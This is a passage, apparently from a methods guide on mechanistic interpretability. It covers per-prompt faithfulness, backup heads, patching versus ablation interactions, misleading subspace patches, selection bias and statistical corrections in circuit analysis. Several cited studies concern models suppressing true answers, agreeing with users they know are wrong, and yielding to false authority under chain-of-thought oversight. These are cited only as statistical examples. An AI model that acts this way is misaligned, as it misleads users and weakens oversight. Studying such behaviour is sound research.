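Some of the missing information came from the object in the sentence. The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack", the answer became correct on 107 of these prompts. In 68 of those cases, holding the S-inhibition heads at their earlier values undid the correction. The object therefore affects the answer partly by changing how strongly the model avoids the repeated name. This fits the earlier finding that the circuit did worst on certain objects, although they don't know which aspect of an object's meaning matters.

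Reproducing a model's errors is a demanding test of an explanation, but an explanation can pass it and still be wrong. Two different mechanisms can make the same mistake, especially when there are only two possible answers. Zhang and colleagues describe reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient.

### What agreement on one prompt can show

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the faithfulness scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. They argue that an ideal circuit's scores should vary little across prompts, because otherwise a good average may only reflect very high and very low scores cancelling out.

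In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reply that much of this variance is harmless. They define unfaithfulness as the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, and measure it separately for each prompt. On one prompt about subject-verb agreement, a GPT-2 small circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but adding connections raised it to around 80.

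An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that four components contribute +2.0, −1.9, +1.5 and −1.5 nats on a certain prompt, so that the model's total is 0.1. Here are the results of adding them to a circuit one at a time:

| Components in the circuit | Circuit's total (nats) | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |

The two-component circuit matches the model perfectly only because the two components it omits happen to cancel on this prompt, and they might not cancel on another. The unfaithfulness of 15 is just as misleading, since it comes from dividing a gap of 1.5 nats by a total of 0.1. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually occurred where the model's own effect was close to zero. The gap in raw units tended to be smaller on those prompts.

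This probably explains Miller and colleagues' most extreme scores. It doesn't explain the missing errors on IOI, because Zhang and colleagues recorded which name scored higher instead of dividing by a small number, and compared prompts on which the gap between the two names was equally small. A faithfulness percentage for one prompt is therefore weak evidence for or against an explanation, but a consistent failure across many prompts of a recognisable kind is much stronger evidence against it.

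Wu and colleagues are more concerned about wording. They found that GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M used different connections for different sentence templates, and they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in endless ways. Their evidence is that the circuits overlap little, and Makou and colleagues showed that small overlap can be misleading. But Rai and colleagues' failed transfers support the same concern, at least for some tasks.

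### Reporting effects example by example

The first step is to plot a histogram of the effect on each prompt, in raw units, to distinguish a small effect everywhere from a large effect on a few prompts. If the paper reports percentages, plotting the effect against the clean logit difference shows which extreme values come from small denominators.

Sign consistency should be reported for both the real intervention and its controls on the same prompts. A random perturbation may lower the logit difference on 60% of prompts because most disturbances do some harm, which would make 70% for the real intervention less impressive than it looks. Rounding error can decide the sign of very small effects, so effects below a threshold chosen in advance should count as zero. Running the unablated model twice with different batch sizes gives a rough idea of the size of this error.

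*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a small experiment example by example. It used 25 prompts on which the language model Minerva 7B seemed to suppress a true answer in favour of a false one. Removing the direction for the false word from the model's activations corrected 11 answers, partly corrected 5, left 6 unchanged and made 3 worse. Removing a random direction of equal size changed the wording of 7 outputs but didn't correct or worsen any of them. Eleven answers were therefore corrected by removing the false word's direction but not the random one, and none the other way round (p = 0.00098). These results support the claim that the direction sometimes blocks the right answer, but it isn't the only obstacle, since fewer than half of the answers became fully correct.

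The next step is to measure the effect in each subgroup named before the experiment. For IOI, these could be name order, sentence template and object. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a head whose effect averages 0.3 but is 0.9 on complex sentences and zero on simple ones. Its guide also warns that finding a difference between subgroups doesn't explain it, or show that the researcher divided the inputs in the right way. If there are no obvious subgroups, Rai and colleagues' method can suggest some by clustering prompts according to which connections matter on each. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses, so a researcher should find them on one set of prompts and test them on another.

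The next step is to read the worst cases. Even a modest random sample can put an upper limit on how common bad failures are. The chance that 59 random prompts all fall outside the worst 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 5% of prompts from the same source are worse than the worst of the 59. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 prompts. Neither limit applies to kinds of prompt that the dataset doesn't contain.

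The last step is to narrow the claim to the inputs on which it holds, and confirm it on new ones. If a head matters only on BABA prompts, the claim should be limited to BABA prompts. But sometimes a different claim explains the exceptions too, and is better than a narrower one. For the invented head with 70 falls and 30 rises, "it favours the right name when that name comes first" would be true, but "it favours the first name" explains all 100 prompts.

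## Checking for backup components and interactions

Even an effect that appears on every prompt can be misleading about what a component does, because the effect also depends on the rest of the network. If a second component supplies the same information, removing the first may change very little, so a small effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant. Removing a component can also destroy the answer when it only enables another one to work, which means a large effect isn't enough to show that the component does what the explanation claims.

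### Two components joined by OR or AND

Putting numbers on Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits shows how joint effects relate to single ones. Suppose components A and B each send a 1 on the clean prompt and a 0 on the corrupted prompt. In an OR arrangement, the logit difference is 3 nats if at least one of them sends a 1. In an AND arrangement, it is 3 nats only if both do. Otherwise it is 0. Here is how each experiment changes the logit difference:

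| Experiment | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A alone | 0 | −3 |
| Noise B alone | 0 | −3 |
| Noise both | −3 | −3 |
| Denoise A alone | +3 | 0 |
| Denoise B alone | +3 | 0 |
| Denoise both | +3 | +3 |

In the OR pair, noising either component alone causes no drop, although noising both removes the whole answer. In the AND pair, each component seems to account for the whole answer. The two drops in the AND pair add up to 6 nats, but the largest possible drop is 3, so single effects can't be read as shares of the total.

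Researchers can compare the fall in performance from ablating components together with the sum of the falls from ablating each one alone. A larger joint fall suggests that the components compensate for each other, as MambaVision's attention blocks seem to, while a smaller one suggests that they depend on each other. The comparison needs a measure with no lower limit, such as the logit difference.

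### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found an OR arrangement in GPT-2 small. After finding the three name mover heads, they ablated all three at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that directly affected the output and called the eight most influential ones "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these closely resembled the name movers. The other four behaved differently, and two of them copied both names equally.

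Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

The researchers measured each layer in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also break later layers.

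To find out why, they ablated one layer and measured the direct effect of every later one. The compensation took two forms. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Late MLPs, which often suppress the top answer, also suppressed it less when the attention layer promoting it was ablated. In this second form, no component takes over the lost computation, so it isn't a backup in the ordinary sense. This reduced suppression made up nearly all of the response in layer 23 of 32.

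In the middle layers, the two forms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributes 2 nats would lower the logit by only 0.6 nats. The invented head from the first section, which had an effect of 0.4 nats, might then have contributed 0.4 / 0.3, or about 1.33 nats. That is half of the 2.67 nats expected from a head that carries all the information about the names. But the 70% comes from whole layers in one model recalling facts, so a researcher can't use it to correct the result for a head in another model and has to measure the compensation each time.

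Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in the first two thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it sometimes made the next layer write in the direction of the missing contribution.

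An ablation can remove both a contribution and the correction that would have followed it, which makes the measured effect smaller than the contribution's size suggests. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in an unusual state, and that the model's response may be a separate kind of self-repair. They found no such correction in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

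### Why patching and ablation can disagree without any repair

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that a component can matter under patching but not under ablation even in a network that has no way to repair itself. This disagreement between the two methods is therefore not enough to show self-repair. The proof uses an idealised network in which the score is a sum of contributions and the sign of the score decides the answer.

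Write c_i(x) for what component i contributes to the score on input x. Patching the component from a donor input A into a receiving input B changes the score on B by

c_i(A) − c_i(B)

while ablating it, which here means deleting its contribution, changes the score by

−c_i(B)

The first quantity depends on the donor and the second doesn't. Neither sets a limit on the other.

For example, suppose the score on B is −1, and each of three components contributes −0.5 on B and +1 on A. Patching any one of them from A into B adds 1.5, which raises the score to +0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating any one adds only 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5 and the answer unchanged. Each component is therefore sufficient to change the answer when patched, but no single component is necessary for the original answer. Ablating all three adds 1.5 and flips the answer.

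The reverse is just as easy to construct. If a component contributes −2 on both inputs, patching preserves that constant contribution and changes nothing, but zero ablation removes it, which adds 2 and flips the answer.

The theorem assumes that deleting one contribution leaves the others unchanged, which isn't generally true of a transformer. Khemais also edited the weights of small transformers in 39 ways. The idealised network predicted the effect of an edit less accurately when the components interacted more (rank correlation of −0.83).

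### Noising as a pure effect plus an interaction

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how to measure that interaction from four runs. Write Y(r, c) for the logit difference, where r is 1 if the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt and 0 if it runs on the corrupted one, and c is the same for the component being tested. The four runs are then:

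- Y(1, 1), the clean run
- Y(1, 0), the noised run
- Y(0, 1), the denoised run
- Y(0, 0), the corrupted run

The noising effect, counted as a fall, is N = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0). The denoising effect is D = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). Both measure what changes when the component switches between its corrupted and clean values, but the rest of the model is in a different state. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction:

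I = N − D = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

Noising therefore measures D + I, and denoising measures D alone. Statisticians call D the pure indirect effect. For component A, I = 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3 in the OR pair and I = 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +3 in the AND pair. A component with a negative interaction matters less when everything else is working, and one with a positive interaction matters more.

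If later layers responded linearly to the residual stream, switching the component would have the same effect in both states and I would be zero. More generally,

I = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything else in the residual stream at that point, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference. The interaction is small when the prompts are nearly the same, because both changes are then small.

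The measurements fit this. On a subject-verb agreement task where the two prompts differ in one word, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996). On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names, falling to 0.15 with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium. On completing a date range with a later year, the correlation was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

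Restoring one name mover head in corrupted runs raised the logit difference by 2.58 nats, more than restoring any other head did. Noising the same head in clean runs lowered the logit difference by only 0.29 nats, which ranked twelfth. The interaction was −2.28 nats. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th when restored, but between 15th and 128th when noised.

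Denoising can miss components that noising finds. Nine heads in the circuit help to detect the repeated name. Noising ranked all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranked only one of them there. The corrupted prompts contained no repeated name, so there was no repetition for these heads to help detect.

Denoising measures a component's effect in a model whose other parts hold corrupted values. That baseline is no more natural than a clean model, so the "pure" effect shouldn't be taken as the true one. Effects measured against the two baselines are different quantities, and a paper that reports only one should state which.

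### Why ablating 144 heads does less than ablating 26

For two components or groups, A and B, the joint fall is

fall from both = fall from A + fall from B + X(A, B)

The cross-interaction X is how much the effect of ablating B changes after A is ablated. It is +3 in the OR pair and −3 in the AND pair. These signs are the opposite of those for I, so readers should check which quantity a paper reports.

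When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with outputs from prompts about unrelated names, the logit difference fell by 3.68 nats. It fell by 4.75 nats when they replaced only the outputs of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating only the circuit on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the result. Shi and colleagues also found that removing this circuit's connections did more damage than removing the entire model's.

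The other 118 heads account for the difference. Ablating them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44 nats, so they help the model when the circuit is intact. After the circuit was ablated, ablating them raised the logit difference by 1.08 nats, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction is the gap between these two effects, −2.52 nats, and it means that whether these heads help or harm depends on what else is running.

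The same measurements suggest that some of the heads classed as backups normally work alongside the name movers. Ablating the name movers barely changed the effects of three of the four backup heads that resemble them. Other backup heads did respond. The effect of one rose from 0.05 to 0.31 nats, and another went from harming the right answer by 0.36 nats to helping it by 0.24.

A negative name mover changed even more, with its contribution rising from −1.25 nats to 0.27 after the ablation. This 1.52-nat shift hides more of the name movers' importance than any reported change in a backup head. As in the Hydra effect, much of the apparent repair comes from a component no longer suppressing the answer.

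Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction as a diagnostic. They don't recommend subtracting it and ranking components by the denoising effect, since that ranking misses heads too. A large interaction is a sign that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components, and that ranking components one at a time may miss part of the mechanism. They concede that fully controlling for interactions would require an exhaustive search over combinations, which is impossible in a large model, but they expect the measurements to help narrow the search.

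A small interaction does not rule out a backup component. The backup head whose effect rose to 0.31 nats had an interaction of only −0.07 in the intact model. Its four runs would not have identified it as a backup, and its role became clear only when the name movers were ablated beforehand.

Good results on artificial benchmarks are weak evidence that a method for finding circuits can handle interactions. In 99 of 129 transformers compiled from known programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction of practically zero for every component and pair of prompts, so a method can do well on these models even if it ignores interactions.

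### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Backups make an important component look unimportant. An unimportant component can also look important, particularly when a researcher patches a single direction within its activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a patch can change the model's output through a dormant pathway, the problem that Grant and colleagues call pernicious.

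They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For input x, its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × (first value) + 2 × (second value) + 1 × (third value) = x

Only the third value carries x to the output. The first varies with x but does not affect the output, and the second would affect the output if it were not always zero.

Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the diagonal direction between the first two values, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using variation in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second value. The researcher would expect the same output if the diagonal direction carried x.

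Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a chosen effect. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. Each direction was supposed to encode which of the two names comes first, so that patching along it would make the model prefer the wrong name.

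| What they patched | Fall in logit difference, MLP | Fall in logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part is the component that the MLP's output weights map to zero. For the residual stream, it is the component that doesn't affect where the name movers attend. Removing this part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP activation, which includes the direction, even slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. The residual stream direction passed both checks, and further tests showed that the S-inhibition heads write to it.

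The residual stream is also a safer place to patch because it is a bottleneck. Everything earlier layers have computed at that position passes through it, whereas information can flow around an MLP. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the patch's success can't show that the MLP had learned anything about names.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond to an earlier version of the paper. They reject the word "illusion" and see such results as facts about how networks distribute information. They also argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the tiny network, the third value is obviously the right place to patch, and patching it changes the output from 1 to 5. When they remove the part of this direction that the output ignores,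 the output rises only to 1.8.

That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed. Removal shortens the direction, but the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, so the good direction passes. The misleading diagonal direction passes too, because only one direction affects the output and removal leaves both pointing along it. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this example, which supports the reply's point that the test isn't decisive alone.

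The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch reversed the model's preference on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also warn that a percentage change can look large when the starting value is small. If there are only two possible answers and the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. In the factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may do no more than produce the answer it was trained to produce.

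The dispute is partly about what to call the MLP result. But if patching a direction in the MLP has an effect and patching the whole activation doesn't, the result doesn't show that the model normally uses the MLP for this information. The two sides also disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper. That version accepts that patching a direction can reveal real structure, and reports that the problem seems worst when a method overfits a small dataset.

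### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

The same problem affects attempts to locate facts by changing them. One editing method, ROME, makes a small change to an MLP's output weights so that the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with, say, "Rome". A successful edit in one layer doesn't show that the model stores the fact there. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that where a fact is localised doesn't predict where editing works best. Edits can succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

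Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a patch adds a multiple t of direction v to an MLP's activation u. If W is the MLP's output matrix, the patch changes the MLP's output from Wu to Wu + tWv. A permanent edit can do the same:

W′ = W + (tWv)bᵀ, with b chosen so that bᵀu = 1

Then W′u = Wu + tWv, so the edited layer gives the same output on this activation as the patched one. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found patches that changed which fact the model recalled, even in layers where patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. Replacing these patches with the equivalent edits made little difference to the model's predictions. An edit can therefore change the model's answer through a layer that played no part in recalling the original answer.

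An editing result is good evidence for a claim about editing, but showing where the model stores a fact requires evidence from the unedited model. To change what the model says about the Eiffel Tower, a researcher should compare edits at several layers directly instead of using a patching experiment to choose one.

### What to run

For a single component, the first step is to patch in both directions on the same pairs of prompts and calculate the interaction for each pair. This takes four runs per pair, but the unpatched clean and corrupted runs can be reused for every component. It requires a real corrupted prompt, because an average activation doesn't come from a single run into which the clean activation could be patched.

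| Noising effect | Denoising effect | Possible explanation | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | Other components supply the same information, or opposing ones weaken | Ablate it together with the suspected backups |
| Large | Small | It needs other components, or the corrupted prompt gives it nothing to act on | Restore it together with its suspected partners |
| Large | Large | It is a main route, or passes on what earlier components computed | Patch the paths into and out of it |
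| Small | Small | It has little role here, or acts only after others fail | Ablate the main components first, then test it again |

The second step is to look for backups without testing every combination of heads. The researcher can ablate the component, measure the direct effect of each later component, and list those whose effect has changed. The list should include components that have stopped opposing the answer as well as those that have started to support it.

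The third step is to ablate the component together with those on the list and compare the joint fall with the sum of the separate falls. The researcher should then repeat the comparison, replacing the listed components with random heads from the same layers. If the joint fall exceeds the sum only with the listed components, this is good evidence for a backup. If it also exceeds the sum with random heads, the ablations may just be damaging the model in general.

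If the claim is about a direction, the researcher should train the direction on many examples, test it on others, and patch the whole activation for comparison. If patching the direction changes the answer but patching the whole activation doesn't, the rest of the activation may carry information that counteracts the direction. Until the researcher finds that information, the patch shows only that the direction can change the answer, not that the model normally uses it.

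## Checking selection, uncertainty and repeatability

Many ablation experiments begin with a search. For example, a researcher might measure every head and keep the five with the largest effects, or train a direction until patching along it changes the answer. The largest measured effects are partly due to chance, so they tend to shrink on new prompts. The search might also have picked other components if the prompts, random seed or settings had been slightly different.

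### How choosing the top five inflates their average

Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a task, but each measured effect has a standard error of 0.10 nats. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the five largest measured effects will be, on average, about 2.16 standard errors above zero. Ablating any one of those five heads would therefore appear to lower the logit difference by about 0.22 nats on average. If the same heads are measured again on new prompts, the new errors are independent of the ones that led to their selection, so the expected average effect is zero.

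True effects differ between real heads. Suppose they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10 nats, the same as the noise. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14 nats, and half of their variance is noise. On average, half of the top five heads' measured effect is also noise.

| Average effect of the chosen five (nats) | No head matters | Heads differ |
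|---|---|---|
| On the prompts used to choose them | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| On held-out prompts | 0 | 0.15 |

In this simple model, the share of the effect that remains equals the correlation between the heads' effects on two separate sets of prompts. Huang's rank correlation between halves was 0.974, which suggests that selection inflated the five heads' average effect by only a few per cent.

Held-out data removes the inflation only if it plays no part in any choice, including the layer, the steering strength and the output measure. If a researcher sees a disappointing held-out result, changes the layer and tests again, the held-out prompts have become selection data. Splitting the prompts in half also raises the standard error by about 40%. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by choosing heads on one half and measuring their effect on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging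 the results. If the two halves lead to different heads, though, the average describes the selection procedure and not any particular set of heads.

### A patching scan that did not hold up

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied how a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model responds to false authority. They gave it multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. To find where this cue acts, they copied activations from the run without the cue into the run with it. The cue lowered the right answer's margin over the suggested one, and they measured the fraction of this loss that each patch restored, clipped to between 0 and 1.

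One study scanned 144 sites, across six layers and 24 token positions, using 33 questions where the cue had changed the answer and 33 matched controls where it hadn't. At some sites, patching restored more in the changed cases than in the controls. The researchers then patched the most promising sites together, and separately tested sites on cases not used to choose them. In both follow-ups, average restoration was lower in the changed cases than in the controls. Of the study's seven patching tests, only the scan showed more restoration in the changed cases.

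The best of 144 sites would probably show a positive difference even if none of them mattered, so the scan was weak evidence. Another of the seven tests used other cases to choose candidate layers, but reintroduced selection by taking the best layer and position within each case, so every score was still a maximum over several sites.

The negative differences are weak evidence too. Suppose a patch raises the margin by 1 nat in both groups. If the cue had lowered the margin by 4 nats in a changed case, the patch restores 25% of the loss. If the cue had lowered it by only 0.5 nats in a control, the patch restores 200%, which the scale cuts off at 100%. The control then seems to respond more, even though the patch had the same effect in nats. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude only that their tests did not isolate a compact mechanism. Comparing the effects in nats would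 help show whether the scaling produced the negative results.

### Intervals from resampling the examples

The usual way to show uncertainty is a bootstrap interval:

1. From the n prompts tested, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the average effect.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

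With 2,000 such resamples of 100 held-out prompts, Huang obtained an interval of 0.353 to 0.474 nats around the chosen heads' average of 0.412. Bootstrapping also requires held-out prompts. In the example where no head matters, bootstrapping the prompts used for selection would give an interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.31 nats, which excludes the true value of zero.

The resampling should also account for how the data is grouped. If 100 prompts come from ten templates, prompts from the same template probably give similar effects, so the researcher should resample whole templates. Resampling individual prompts would usually make the interval too narrow.

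Ordinary confidence intervals also assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) covers the common case where the researcher watches the results and stops when they look convincing. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound guarantees an error of at most 0.05, with 95% confidence, after 738 prompts. Asiaee's simplest method spreads the 5% chance of error over every possible stopping point, which widens the margin at 738 prompts to about 0.11. In Asiaee's experiments, a method that adapts to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest one.

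Each kind of interval covers only the variation that the researcher has reproduced:

| What the researcher repeats | What the interval covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling prompts with the components fixed | Which prompts happened to be in the sample | The choice of components, other wordings, settings |
| Resampling prompts and rerunning the search | The choice of components as well | Other wordings, settings |
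| Rerunning with new random seeds | Random steps in the method | Any prompts or settings held fixed |
| Rewriting the prompts | Wording | Settings |
| Changing defensible settings | Analysis choices | Other tasks and models |

Huang's interval is of the first kind. It applies to five particular heads, chosen using one random split of prompts in a single format, under zero ablation. None of these intervals covers retraining the model from different random weights.

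### Correcting for many comparisons

If a researcher tests 144 heads that have no effect, about seven will pass a threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that 60 such tests produce three false positives on average.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, m, which keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

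The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepts the k smallest. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented set of ten tests, where the other five are all above 0.2:

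| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.0053 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.019 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.040 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

Without correction, all five results would count as significant. One remains significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm suits a short list of claims that each have to be right, while Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, suits a search whose results will be tested again.

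A stricter threshold also requires more random control sets, as in Kadir and Sonntag's study. The Bonferroni threshold for 144 heads is 0.00035, which no head could meet with fewer than 2,879 control sets.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 18 intervention results from six models and three methods, and 14 remain significant. Two of the other four are ceiling effects from a model whose baseline rate was already 100%.

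The researcher also has to decide which tests to include in the correction. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) corrects across all 95 confirmatory p-values, of which 63 remain significant. Correcting each experiment separately would not have accounted for the number of experiments. No method can correct for layers or output measures that a researcher tried and didn't report. These methods also adjust only the significance threshold, so the effect estimates that pass it are still inflated until someone measures the effects on new data.

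### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder can split one layer's activations into tens of thousands of features, and many of them will correlate with any given label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate by giving each feature a fake counterpart, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the real features, but contain no information about the label beyond what the real features contain.

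The researcher fits one classifier to the real features and the knockoffs together, then calculates a score for each feature j:

W_j = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|

A useful feature should beat its knockoff. A useless one is equally likely to win or lose, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. For a target rate q, the method picks the smallest threshold t at which

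(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia 70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The ratio could not exceed 0.1, so at most 11 features can have scored below −0.158.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and the rest don't. The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so it can't show that the rest carry no information. The classifier also favours solutions with few nonzero weights, so a feature that duplicates another may get zero weight. Enkhbayar reads the most negative scores as signs of misleading features, but useless features would produce some negative scores by chance.

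The guarantee depends on the knockoffs matching the real features' distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian approximation, even though sparse features are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also used only one random seed. More importantly for ablation, the method tests whether a feature is associated with the label, not whether the model uses it. It would be best used here to shortlist features to ablate on new prompts.

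### How much a circuit changes with the data

A bootstrap for a circuit has to repeat the whole search on each resample. Méloux and colleagues did this after measuring how much each connection's effect varies across prompts in GPT-2 small. When they patched each connection on each prompt, the standard deviation of the effects was typically close to half their mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

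The average effect can be precise even when prompts vary this much. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a circuit search has to rank thousands of connections and choose a cutoff. A small error can move a connection across the cutoff, which changes the circuit even though no average has changed much.

Méloux and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They used gradient-based methods to search for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on IOI, subject-verb agreement and the later-year task.

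| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts (100 bootstrap datasets) | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 connections with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data, so the first two rows should be similar if the datasets are the same size. The gap may come from differences between the setups. The last row also covers fewer tasks, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts.

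Changing the method's settings had an even larger effect. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on IOI, changing how the method estimates gradients lowered the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.071. The circuits had six and nine connections, and shared only one of the 14 distinct connections. Both circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. These results show that the search is unreliable, but provide little evidence on whether two circuits that both explain the model well would differ as much.

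Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. At 0.8, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 89. They stress that the field still has to agree on a principled threshold. They distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, where several circuits fit equally well even with unlimited data. Low overlap is consistent with either.

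High overlap is possible. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average of 0.973 for image classifiers across searches with 40 random seeds. Changing the seed is a milder test than resampling the data, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.561. A stable search can also be consistently wrong, so overlap can't replace tests of faithfulness.

### How much the claim changes with the analysis

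Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would draw the same conclusion from the same model. The study was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Circuits are one possible source of evidence for this. Mahale varied seven choices in analyzing GPT-2 small on the IOI task, including the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the output measure and the rule for circuit size. Every option came from published software.

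One search method failed to run, leaving 15,840 combinations, which Mahale calls specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

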